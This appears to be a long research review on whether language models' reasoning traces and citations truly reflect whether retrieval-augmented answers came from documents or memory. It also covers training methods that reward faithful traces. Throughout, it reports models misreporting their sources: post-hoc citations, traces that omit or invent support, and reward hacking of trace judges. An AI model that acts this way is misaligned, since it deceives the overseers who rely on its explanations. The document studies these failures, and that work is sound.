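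## What does the trace report when documents contradict the model's memory?

When a retrieved page gives Palito Ortega's birth year as 1941 and the model also learned that year in training, a correct answer that cites the page doesn't show which source the model used. This ambiguity is common in grounded question answering because models have already learned many of the facts on retrieved pages.

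Researchers test whether an answer comes from the document or the model's memory by making the two disagree. They replace a fact in the document with a false one, ask the question again and record whether the answer changes to match. Recent papers credit the method to a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, who swapped names in passages.

### Changing the birth year

Suppose a researcher changes the year on Ortega's page to 1953 but doesn't change the film's page. The table lists the model's possible answers, the reasons that might appear in its trace, and what each combination implies.

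| Answer | Reason given in the trace | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | the page gives 1953 | The document supplied the answer, and the trace reports this. |
| 1953 | the model remembers 1953 | The document supplied the answer, but the trace credits memory. |
| 1953 | the page is wrong and the year is 1941 | The document supplied the answer, which contradicts the trace. |
| 1941 | the page gives 1941 | Memory supplied the answer, and the trace misquotes the page. |
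| 1941 | the page gives 1953, but the model remembers 1941 | Memory supplied the answer, and the trace reports this. |
| 1941 | the page gives 1953 | Memory supplied the answer, which contradicts the trace. |
| 1941 or 1953 | none | The answer reveals its source, but the trace leaves it out. |
| both years | the page and memory disagree | The model had both years, and the trace reports the conflict. |
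| another year | any | The test can't identify the source. |

These readings assume that nothing in training linked Ortega with 1953 and that 1941 no longer appears in the documents. The case where the trace misquotes the page should worry an auditor most, because the same behaviour with an unaltered page would produce a trace with no errors. Even in the first row, the model might have copied 1953 straight from the page without using the sentence in its trace, and checking this requires editing the trace.

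The test is also weaker evidence about the original question than it seems. It shows only which source the model follows when its memory and the document conflict. A model that switches to 1953 may still have relied on memory when the two agreed.

### How often memory wins

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this experiment on six open models, using 800 questions and five retrieved passages per question. Most of the altered facts were dates. Among the answers whose source could be identified, the share that came from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). For Llama-3.1-8B it was 15.7%.

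Small details of the method change these figures. At first the researchers edited the passages but not their titles, which left some of the old values visible and roughly doubled the measured rates. The choice of false date also matters, perhaps because dates further from the true one are less plausible. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years.

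In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave the altered value but also stated the value it remembered and objected that the source looked wrong. The researchers hadn't planned for this kind of answer, which the other five models gave six times in total. The 13.3% figure counts these answers as following the document. Excluding them would raise it to 20%.

### What decides between document and memory

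Early studies seemed to disagree about how often models follow a document that contradicts their memory. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models in Longpre and colleagues' study answered from memory 47% of the time, while those in a later study by Xie and colleagues followed the document 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. Longpre and colleagues replaced a name in an existing passage, whereas Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that supported the false answer. The amount of evidence also seems to matter, since models given 50 to 100 passages in another early study answered from memory less than 3.6% of the time.

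Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models with short prompts that assert, for example, that London is the capital of Poland and then ask for Poland's capital. Larger models tended to answer from memory more often, partly because small ones had never learned some of the facts. Models also tended to answer from memory more often for countries that people write about often, but this pattern was clear in only 17 of the 31 and disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. Replacing the bare assertion with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow the document.

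The wording of the question had a larger effect than any of these. With Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of answers drawn from memory by 95 percentage points. A rate measured with one prompt therefore poorly predicts how the same model will behave with another.

A model told to answer only from memory or only from a passage can still be influenced by the other source. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and then showed it passages. It was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with what it knew, 71.8% when the passage made a far-fetched contrary claim, and 33.7% when the contrary claim was believable. When told to use only the passage, it did about 31 points worse with far-fetched claims than with claims it already accepted. Repeating a passage increased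 models' reliance on it about as much as adding an explanation of why it was right.

### When the trace is older than the evidence

A trace can preserve a claim that the documents no longer contain. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) had models write a trace from one version of the evidence, then swapped in the other version before the final answer. In one example, the model wrote its trace from a passage with a false birthplace for the comedian Jimmy Fallon, then received the correct passage before answering.

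When the model continued from the old trace in its own thinking block, it repeated the outdated conclusion in 65.6% to 87.0% of conflicts. The researchers also sent the same trace and evidence as a new request, with the evidence last and thinking switched off. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b then followed the current evidence in 78.0% of conflicts on HotpotQA, up from 24.0%. For two of the three models compared, the order of the inputs explained most of the difference. Asking a model to verify the trace did not fix the problem, but letting it reason again corrected most conflicts.

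Removing the trace reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both arrangements, so a test that only deletes traces would have suggested they were about equally useful. It would not have shown how differently the model treats a trace that conflicts with the evidence. In the continued answers, the outdated trace was faithful but no longer grounded in the evidence.

### Does the trace change when the decision does?

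If a trace reports why a model chose the document or its memory, it should change when the model makes the opposite choice. Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested this in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* with 200 questions, half about the most-viewed subjects in a question set built from Wikidata and half about the least-viewed. The count of eight models includes versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with thinking switched off.

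The model was tested under four prompt conditions. In the first two, it saw its own earlier answer and then a document that contradicted it. These two conditions used the same prompt, but one covered famous subjects and the other obscure ones. In the third, the model was told to answer only from the document. In the fourth, it was told to answer from its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The model wrote its reasoning, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and then answered.

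On obscure subjects, the same model sometimes followed the document under the first kind of prompt and rejected it under the last, or the reverse. Jeripity Venkata found 71 such pairs of traces. He removed phrases such as "the document says" from both traces and compared the remaining text with a sentence encoder. The average similarity was 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs with the same answer and 0.140 for traces about different questions.

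One pair concerns Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer whom the document called a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the document's claim in one answer and rejected it in the other, but both times it mentioned that he was an astronomer, co-discovered a comet in 1965, and taught the guitar. Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of a trace displays knowledge and stays much the same whatever the model decides. Only GPT-4o's traces changed reliably with its answers. In the five pairs he read, GPT-4o stated specific facts when the prompt showed its own earlier answer before the document, and admitted uncertainty when the prompt told it to answer from its own knowledge.

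This is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its reference list still gives "Others" as the author of some entries. It has 3 to 13 pairs per model, all about obscure subjects, so the result doesn't cover the well-known facts that models are most likely to stick to when a document contradicts them.

### Is text similarity a fair measure?

Text similarity seems poorly suited to measuring whether a trace reports the model's choice between a document and its memory. Two traces about Ortega will both mention his films, songs and nationality, so most of their words will match even if they plainly state opposite decisions, such as "so I accept the page's 1953" and "so I keep to 1941". Comparing them with traces about other questions mainly shows that texts on the same subject resemble each other.

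Removing the source phrases makes this worse, because a trace would use phrases like "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" to report where its answer came from. Two completely faithful traces could differ only in those phrases and score as nearly identical once they are removed. In the Seki example, though, other sentences distinguish the two decisions. One trace suggests that there may be another man of the same name who is a politician, and the other states that the claim doesn't fit what the model knows.

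The shared facts may also influence the answer. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that on simple factual questions, traces often list related facts instead of deriving an answer, and proposed that writing them down helps the model retrieve the correct answer. If so, the same list of facts could contribute to both answers, and the final weighing would determine which one the model gives.

More direct evidence from the same study suggests that the traces mostly matched the model's decision and did not claim to already know the document's false fact. Out of 2,263 responses that followed the document, Jeripity Venkata confirmed only one in which the trace had concluded that the document was wrong. An automatic search for traces that claimed independent knowledge of the false fact flagged 15.2% of Llama 4 Maverick's responses and 3.6% to 6.2% of the other models', but about 40% of those flags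 were mistaken. Llama did invent some support, including a village called The Hague in Nebraska.

The traces were less informative about why the model decided as it did. On obscure subjects, a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would follow the document. Confidence on these subjects was also slightly higher when the model had known the fact beforehand, but this prior knowledge explained only about 2% of the variation in confidence. Jeripity Venkata recommends that overseers watch confidence instead of the argument, though the signal seems too weak to rely on so heavily.

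### Valid traces that omit the deciding evidence

A trace can also be sound throughout but omit what changed the answer. In *Correct but Incomplete*, a 2026 conference paper, Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie added the correct answer to the prompt, presented as a user's guess. They took 180 cases, 30 from each of six small open models, in which this addition changed a wrong answer to the right one.

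Depending on the model, 90% to 100% of the traces never mentioned the user's guess. Of these, 37% to 59% still gave a valid argument for the answer. In the running example, a model that had answered 1925 might write, after the user suggests 1941, that Ortega directed the film and was born in 1941. Everything in the trace would be true, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that the user's remark had changed the answer.

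The experiment gave models a guess instead of a retrieved document, so it is a kind of hint test, and models may respond differently to a source they are supposed to cite. One researcher made all the validity judgements. Some answers may also have changed because of the prompt's different wording rather than the content of the guess. Qwen 2.5's accuracy on school arithmetic rose by only 2.5 points, so chance may explain some of the changes. A model that knows the target might also find a valid derivation it had missed and actually use it, in which case the trace is incomplete but not invented. Richards and colleagues claim only that invented traces exist, and that nobody can yet estimate how common they are on ordinary questions.

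### Citations added after the fact

A citation appears to show where a claim came from, but most checks test only whether the cited page supports the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this citation correctness in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. For citation faithfulness, they also require that the page causally affected the claim. If the model answers from memory and then looks for a page that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful, even if its precision and recall are high.

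To look for such citations, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for retrieval, answer questions and cite its sources. They then added a few words from the answer to the end of another document and ran the model again. In the running example, they might add "Palito Ortega" to a page about a football club. A model that cites pages because they contributed to its answer should ignore the added words.

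Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues note that this evidence comes from a single model and that the added text might change how the model arrives at its answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and included a control, missing from the original, that left out the added words. This control matters most for documents the model had already cited. With the added words, the model cited such documents somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases, but it had cited all of them without the words, so these citations don't show that the words had an effect. Wallat and colleagues looked for citations attached to the copied statement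 itself, so their 55% may be less inflated than this result suggests.

For relevant documents that the model hadn't cited before, the control rate is zero and the effect is real. The citation moved to the altered document in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other Wikipedia-based datasets, and 2.9% on web documents. Three search models trained with reinforcement learning to give correct answers did about as badly, and one slightly worse. These rates are far below the 57% for Command R+, perhaps because Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, while Command R+ could add the altered document without dropping the original one.

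A citation that moves because of four copied words depends on matching text. The answer itself may not have come from memory, since the model could have read the right page and then chosen its citation carelessly. The document-swap experiment gives more direct evidence. For the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the documents. Since the researchers had removed the remembered value from every passage, none of the cited pages contained it. A reader would see, for example, "born in 1941" with a link to a page that gives 1953.

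An entailment model should catch that mismatch, but the one Abbas and colleagues used could not tell claims from memory apart from claims from documents. They say this happens because a model answering from memory picks a document that agrees with its memory. That explains the failure on unaltered documents, but in this experiment no document agreed with the model's memory. The entailment model gave low scores even to claims copied from the documents, so it probably failed because it handles dates badly.

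### Evidence from inside the model

Studies of models' internal activity partly show how models choose between document and memory. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the intermediate result after each layer into word probabilities, as if it were the final output. In every family of models, the probabilities of the remembered capital and the one in the prompt separated clearly only in the second half of the network. The preference may form earlier than the point where this method makes it readable. The models answered without writing a trace, so the experiment can't show whether a trace would have reported the preference.

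*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examined how one 8-billion-parameter model produces citations internally. As Abbas and colleagues summarise it, the citations came from shallow rules that ran in parallel with the process that produced the answer. If that holds for other models, their citations could be right most of the time without showing where the claims came from.

Abbas and colleagues also tested ten ways to detect when an answer came from memory without altering the documents. The best method compared the probability of the disputed word with and without the documents in the prompt. Given one claim from memory and one from a document, it ranked them correctly about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They judge this too inaccurate to act on. The method also measures whether the model knew the fact, not whether it used that knowledge.

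### Is agreement with memory harmless?

One could reply that none of this matters when the answer is right, since a reader who follows the link finds 1941 on the page. Abbas and colleagues argue that a page can't confirm a claim it didn't produce, but this seems too strong, because two sources that agree independently are better evidence than one source and a copy of it. However, the model may have learned the year from the same Wikipedia page in training, so its memory and the page are often not independent. Memory can also be the better source, for example if 1953 is a misprint and the model keeps to 1941.

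*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) offers only limited support for this relaxed view. The researchers replaced the people, places, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones, then asked nine models the same reasoning questions about both versions. When a model got an invented version wrong, it gave the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. But the questions used the invented names too, so there was little to prompt the real-world answer. Models were less accurate when only about half of the details were replaced, which puts familiar names beside false facts, than when none or all of them were.

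In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.7% of the questions correctly on the real documents and 92.3% on the invented ones, so its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document, all nine models did significantly worse on the invented version. Tests on well-known subjects therefore overstate how well a model will read documents about unfamiliar people and products, which make up most of an organisation's own files.

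The model should follow whichever is right, the page or its memory, and the person asking often knows more about which that is than the model does. In an unplanned response, the largest Qwen model gave both the page's date and the one it remembered, and objected to the source. This leaves the reader to decide which date to accept.

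## Does training for faithful reasoning work?

Three systems from 2025 and 2026 train models to write more informative reasoning traces by rewarding the trace as well as the answer. Graders rated the traces as better supported after training, and the answers were at least as accurate as before. There is much less evidence that the improved traces produced those answers.

### How a model learns to search

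Search-R1's training starts with an ordinary language model and a search tool. The model alternates between thinking and searching until it answers or reaches a limit on searches. A program compares the answer with the reference and gives a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Training then updates the model's parameters to make the text of better-rewarded transcripts more likely, excluding the retrieved passages because the model didn't write them.

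The update depends on whether a reward is higher than the model would normally earn. In one common method, called GRPO, the model writes several transcripts for the same question, and a program standardises their rewards:

advantage of a transcript = (its reward − mean reward) / standard deviation.

Suppose a model answers the question about *El Tío Disparate* eight times and gives the correct answer, 1941, in four of them. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each transcript with the correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each of the others has −1. One transcript that answers 1941 might quote the pages on the film and on Ortega, while another might falsely state that Birri directed the film. Because both have the same advantage, the update raises the probability of the false sentence as well as the accurate quotation.

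If a model is rewarded only for correct answers, reasoning that leads to more of them should become more common over many questions. But a correct answer receives the same reward whether the trace produced it or had no effect on it.

Exact match also discourages refusals. *EchoSpec* (2026) points out that a refusal and a wrong answer both earn 0, so guessing earns more on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with Search-R1's method and tested it on questions whose evidence they had deleted. Within 100 training steps, the share of these questions it declined to answer fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%.

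### Scoring the links in a search transcript

Zhou and colleagues built VERITAS, a training method based on the three links in a transcript introduced earlier. They score each link differently.

For the link from thought to query, an entailment model checks whether the thinking block supports the search query that follows it. Because a query is not really a claim, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judges whether the query is a reasonable next step.

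To assess whether the reasoning is faithful to the retrieved text, a judge reads both and answers yes or no. The formal definition requires a valid summary of the new evidence or a valid deduction from it, but the judge is prompted to check only whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information. A thinking block that discusses a page about a film but misreads the director's name could therefore pass.

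To check the link from thought to answer, a program searches the last thinking block for the text of the answer. It would accept a block that reads "Ortega can't have been born in 1941" when the answer is 1941, and reject one that expresses the right answer in different words.

The table gives scores on HotpotQA, from 0 to 1, for three search models that learned from answer rewards. All have 7 billion parameters.

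| Model | Exact match | Thought to query | Use of retrieved text | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.433 | 0.817 | 0.564 | 0.774 |
| ReSearch | 0.406 | 0.808 | 0.586 | 0.912 |
| DeSA | 0.424 | 0.256 | 0.160 | 0.485 |

DeSA was almost as accurate as Search-R1 but scored far lower on every link. Its thought-to-query score was only 0.256, although Zhou and colleagues write that all the models they evaluated scored high on this measure.

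Search-R1 failed a question about the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. The search returned a page on the banker Walter Sachs, which lists Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as his parents. The model wrote that there was no information about her husband, even though the page names him. It then searched again and answered "partner", which is the son's position at Goldman Sachs. The trace doesn't explain how the model arrived at the son's position.

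Adding a format reward made Search-R1's traces much worse. The second version mentioned earlier was trained with this reward, which is given for transcripts with the required structure. Average exact match across seven benchmarks stayed about level, at 0.431 without the format reward and 0.436 with it, but the score for using retrieved text fell from 0.608 to 0.363, and the thought-to-answer score fell from 0.808 to 0.150. Zhou and colleagues found that the model often issued its next query without discussing the passages it had just retrieved. It also tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer.

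### What VERITAS changed

VERITAS adds the scores for the links to the answer reward:

R = w₁ × (exact match) + w₂ × (use of retrieved text) + w₃ × (thought to query) + w₄ × (thought to answer).

In the version that rewards two links, the weights are 1, 0.05, 0 and 0.02. Zhou and colleagues set the thought-to-query weight to zero because they considered those scores already high enough. A correct answer earns 1.07 with a perfect trace and 1 with a bad one, while a wrong answer earns at most 0.07. The trace score therefore matters mainly when comparing transcripts whose answers are equally good. Weights above 0.05 lowered performance.

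The timing of the rewards also matters. During the first pass through the training questions, the model receives only the answer reward. The other rewards then increase gradually over half a pass. The table shows averages over the seven benchmarks.

| Training | Exact match | Use of retrieved text | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, answer reward only | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| VERITAS, adding use of retrieved text | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
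| VERITAS, adding thought to answer | 0.439 | 0.652 | 0.865 |
| VERITAS, adding both | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.870 |

When the researchers rewarded the use of retrieved text from the start, the model's score rose further, to 0.766, but exact match was only 0.433. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developers wanted. They also found that rewarding the trace early made the model explore fewer ways of answering. Still, 0.433 is no worse than Search-R1's accuracy. A developer who cared more about traces might prefer this version if the higher score reflected better reasoning.

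Zhou and colleagues conclude that more faithful reasoning made the model more accurate, but the results for individual benchmarks give little support for this. On 2WikiMultihopQA, exact match rose by 0.042, the largest gain of the seven benchmarks, while the score for using retrieved text rose only from 0.349 to 0.354. The format reward raised exact match there almost as much, even though it nearly halved the retrieved-text score. On Natural Questions, the use of retrieved text improved most, by 0.171, but exact match rose by only 0.004. The second-largest accuracy gain was on Bamboogle, where it amounts to about four more correct answers out of 125.

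The overall gain is probably real. Three repeat runs of VERITAS with different random seeds averaged 0.442, 0.446 and 0.445. The researchers had no comparable repeat runs for Search-R1, because each run takes dozens of processors several days.

### How reliable is the judge?

Claude was too slow and expensive to grade every transcript during training, so Zhou and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate its labels. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples by whether a Search-R1 thinking block used the retrieved text, and trained the Qwen model on 24,000 of them. To validate this smaller judge, one author annotated 100 further examples. The Qwen judge agreed with the author on 91 of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 85, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 87.

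That is good agreement, but one annotator and 100 examples leave considerable uncertainty. The examples also came from Search-R1, which had not been trained to score well with this judge. The judge seems less reliable on unfamiliar transcripts. On Natural Questions, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88% of Search-R1's ordinary transcripts but only 73% of those from the version with a format reward.

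The same small judge also scored the final results on their use of retrieved text. The rise from 0.608 to 0.697 therefore shows that the model learned to score higher with this judge. The improvement might have been smaller with a different judge.

### CRAFT and its structured trace

*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CRAFT, which trains a model to answer from a fixed set of documents without searching. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who built the chain-of-relations system.) The full trace has four fields. For the running example, the first would be a plan to find out who directed the film and when that person was born. The second would list the documents the model intends to use, the third would give reasoning that cites them, and the fourth would give the answer, 1941.

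Four rewards of equal weight apply to this trace:

- Format earns 1 if all the fields are present and in order. Otherwise, the citation and answer rewards are also zero.
- Citation earns 1 if the model lists exactly the documents that the question needs, 0.5 if it lists some of them or adds others, and 0 if it lists none of them.
- Answer earns 1 for an exact match.
- Faithfulness is the average of four yes-or-no checks by a model judge. The judge checks whether the reasoning follows the plan, whether it cites only the listed documents, whether those documents support its claims, and whether the answer follows.

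In the final evaluation, the judge gives each trace a single verdict on its overall consistency. The table shows the results, in percent, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MuSiQue.

| Training | Exact match | Judged faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.83 | 58.47 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.01 | 51.22 |
| Reinforcement learning without the faithfulness reward | 51.53 | 81.96 |
| Reinforcement learning with all four rewards | 53.13 | 83.87 |

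Training greatly improved exact match and judged faithfulness, but little of the gain came from the faithfulness reward. Training without that reward raised exact match by 15.70 points and judged faithfulness by 23.49, compared with 17.30 and 25.40 when the reward was included. Across three benchmarks and four versions of the trace, the reward improved both scores in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 1.75 points for exact match and 1.89 for judged faithfulness.

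The citation reward might explain some of the remaining improvement, since it also teaches the model to choose relevant evidence. A shorter trace, with only reasoning and an answer, removes that possibility because it has no citation field. When the model was trained to produce this shorter trace with only the format and answer rewards, judged faithfulness rose from 76.53% to 81.68% on MuSiQue but fell slightly on HotpotQA, from 93.72% to 92.96%. Rewarding answers therefore doesn't always make traces less faithful, at least when the model is given the right documents.

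Comparing the model that writes this shorter trace with a version that writes only an answer gives some evidence about process faithfulness. Both versions learned from the same two rewards. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the model scored 73.59% with reasoning and 60.34% without it, so the reasoning text probably contributed to some of the answers, though the extra computation may have helped too. On MuSiQue, the model that wrote reasoning did worse, at 46.24% against 49.95%. A trained model's dependence on its trace may therefore vary by benchmark.

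### Traces that please the judge

VERITAS and CRAFT both base their rewards on a judge's reading of the text. The earlier Ortega trace, which cites the right pages for an answer the model produced from memory, would receive the full reward under both. In ordinary training data, the documents and the reference answers agree, so a model can answer from memory and use the documents only to justify the answer without losing any reward.

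CRAFT's smallest models show that a judge can approve a model's reasoning traces even when its answers are wrong. A model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained to write traces without a plan, answered 0% of MuSiQue questions correctly, but the judge approved 90.76% of its traces. A model of the same size, trained to write only reasoning and an answer, also got 0% on HotpotQA, with 91.82% of its traces approved. These models might be copying true sentences from the documents and repeating part of them as the answer. Such traces could pass because, without a plan, the judge no longer checks that the reasoning addresses each part of the question.

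The faithfulness score can also drop sharply because outputs are in the wrong format. Training the 3-billion-parameter model with a trace that omits the document list raised its exact match on MuSiQue from 17.43% to 31.88% but lowered its judged faithfulness from 38.53% to 0.75%. Only 1.5% of the model's outputs had the required format, which probably explains most of the drop.

The results at 7 billion parameters are more credible. Two annotators checked 500 MuSiQue traces from the trained CRAFT model, and the judge's verdicts matched theirs on 93% of individual checks. But the judge was more lenient about evidence, passing 25 of the 108 traces in which the annotators found claims that the cited documents didn't support. The same judge provided the training reward and the final scores, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the human check reduces this circularity but doesn't remove it.

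On MultiHopRAG, a benchmark of news questions not used in CRAFT's training, the share of traces judged faithful rose from 19.02% to 48.73%. The improvement carried over to new material, but more than half of the traces were still judged unfaithful.

Training may improve a trace without changing how the model reaches its answer. One question required the average income in the home country of the television producer Aaron Spelling. Before training, the model confused him with someone else, wrote that he was English, and then correctly gave the American figure of $59,039. After training, it wrote that Spelling was American and gave the same figure. The new trace is better grounded and consistent with its answer. But the first trace suggests that the model could reach $59,039 without relying on the nationality it wrote, and it may have done so again after training. Liu and colleagues do not claim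 that CRAFT's traces recover the model's internal process.

### A later test on medical questions

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to search clinical guidelines, drug databases and medical abstracts. The model writes a summary of its evidence with a citation for each claim, then answers. They illustrate the problem with a model that recommends the right heart drug but claims from memory that it reduces events by 38%, when the cited trial found 14%.

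In VERITAS, a right answer still earns most of the reward when its trace is bad. MedAgent-R1 withholds the answer reward entirely unless every claim passes a check:

R = (correct answer × gate) + 0.5 × support + smaller terms for how it searches.

An entailment model estimates the probability that each claim's cited evidence supports it. If every claim scores above 0.7, "support" is the average score and the gate is 1. Otherwise, support is −0.5 and the gate is 0. Without the smaller terms, a correct answer whose claims all score 0.9 earns 1.45, while the same answer with one unsupported claim earns −0.25.

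| Training | Answers correct | Claims without a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.64% | 16.5% |
| Answer reward only | 74.56% | 31.8% |
| MedAgent-R1 without the gate | 74.95% | 12.8% |
| MedAgent-R1 | 75.12% | 4.7% |

These results confirm that a faithfulness reward needn't reduce accuracy, but they don't show a clear gain, because the difference between 74.56% and 75.12% is about as large as the variation between training runs. The effect on the traces is much larger than the one CRAFT's ablation found. Removing all the support rewards but keeping the reward terms for searching left 28.5% of claims without a supporting citation. The final grader, GPT-5.5, was not the grader used in training, so the result doesn't just show that the model learned to satisfy its training grader. Physicians' labels also agreed well with GPT-5.5's.

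Answer-only training harmed the medical model's traces but mostly improved CRAFT's. One likely reason is that CRAFT's model always had the necessary documents, mixed with distractors. The medical model chose its own searches and could answer many questions from memory, so it had less need to use what it found. The two scores also measure different things, since a true claim with no citation counts against the medical model.

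Chen and colleagues also tested whether the evidence had a causal effect on the answers by replacing the retrieved text with irrelevant material. Accuracy fell by 17 points for MedAgent-R1 and by 5 points for the model with only an answer reward. The gated reward seems to have made the answers depend more on retrieved text. But a fall of 17 points from about 75% would still leave 58% correct, more than guessing would produce on mostly four-option questions. The test does not show whether the evidence affected the answer through the written summary. Chen and colleagues state that their method enforces grounding but not causal faithfulness.

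### Causal tests after training

A direct test would give Search-R1 and VERITAS the same questions and apply the Birri edit and its reworded control to both models' traces. If the trace has more influence on VERITAS's answers, they should change to 1925 more often than Search-R1's. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report such a test on their trained models. The shortcut-blocking training changes covered earlier were tested by editing the trace, but not on questions with retrieved documents.

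Studies of other tasks show that researchers can run these tests after training but must interpret the results carefully. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that decides whether to intervene or stay silent. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, which suggested that the reasoning mattered, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more of them. Compared with that control, the content of the reasoning had a measurable but modest influence.

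*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) inserted wrong reasons into the traces of an agent playing ALFWorld, a household game. The original model followed the wrong reason in 81.75% of cases, and the trained model in 28.25%. The training made the agent more robust, but the agent would appear less faithful on the usual trace-edit score because the inserted text had less influence. Removing the reasoning lowered the trained agent's accuracy from 86.50% to 80.75%, so the reasoning did matter in some cases. If a version of VERITAS ignored the Birri edit, that result would be just as hard to interpret.

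Some newer work builds an intervention into training, but it targets the documents and not the trace. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards each search for the information its results add compared with random documents. Average exact match was 0.430 with this baseline and 0.403 with a baseline that removed the documents, a gap the researchers attribute to the difference in length. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) also tests the causal value of documents in a search agent, and states that it does not intervene on the agent's underlying reasoning.

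*EchoSpec* includes training questions whose evidence has been rewritten to change the correct answer, and others whose evidence has been deleted. If Ortega's page were rewritten to say 1953 and only 1953 earned a reward, a model would gain nothing by answering 1941 from memory and citing the page afterwards. But as with the altered page discussed earlier, only editing the trace could show whether the written steps affected the answer.
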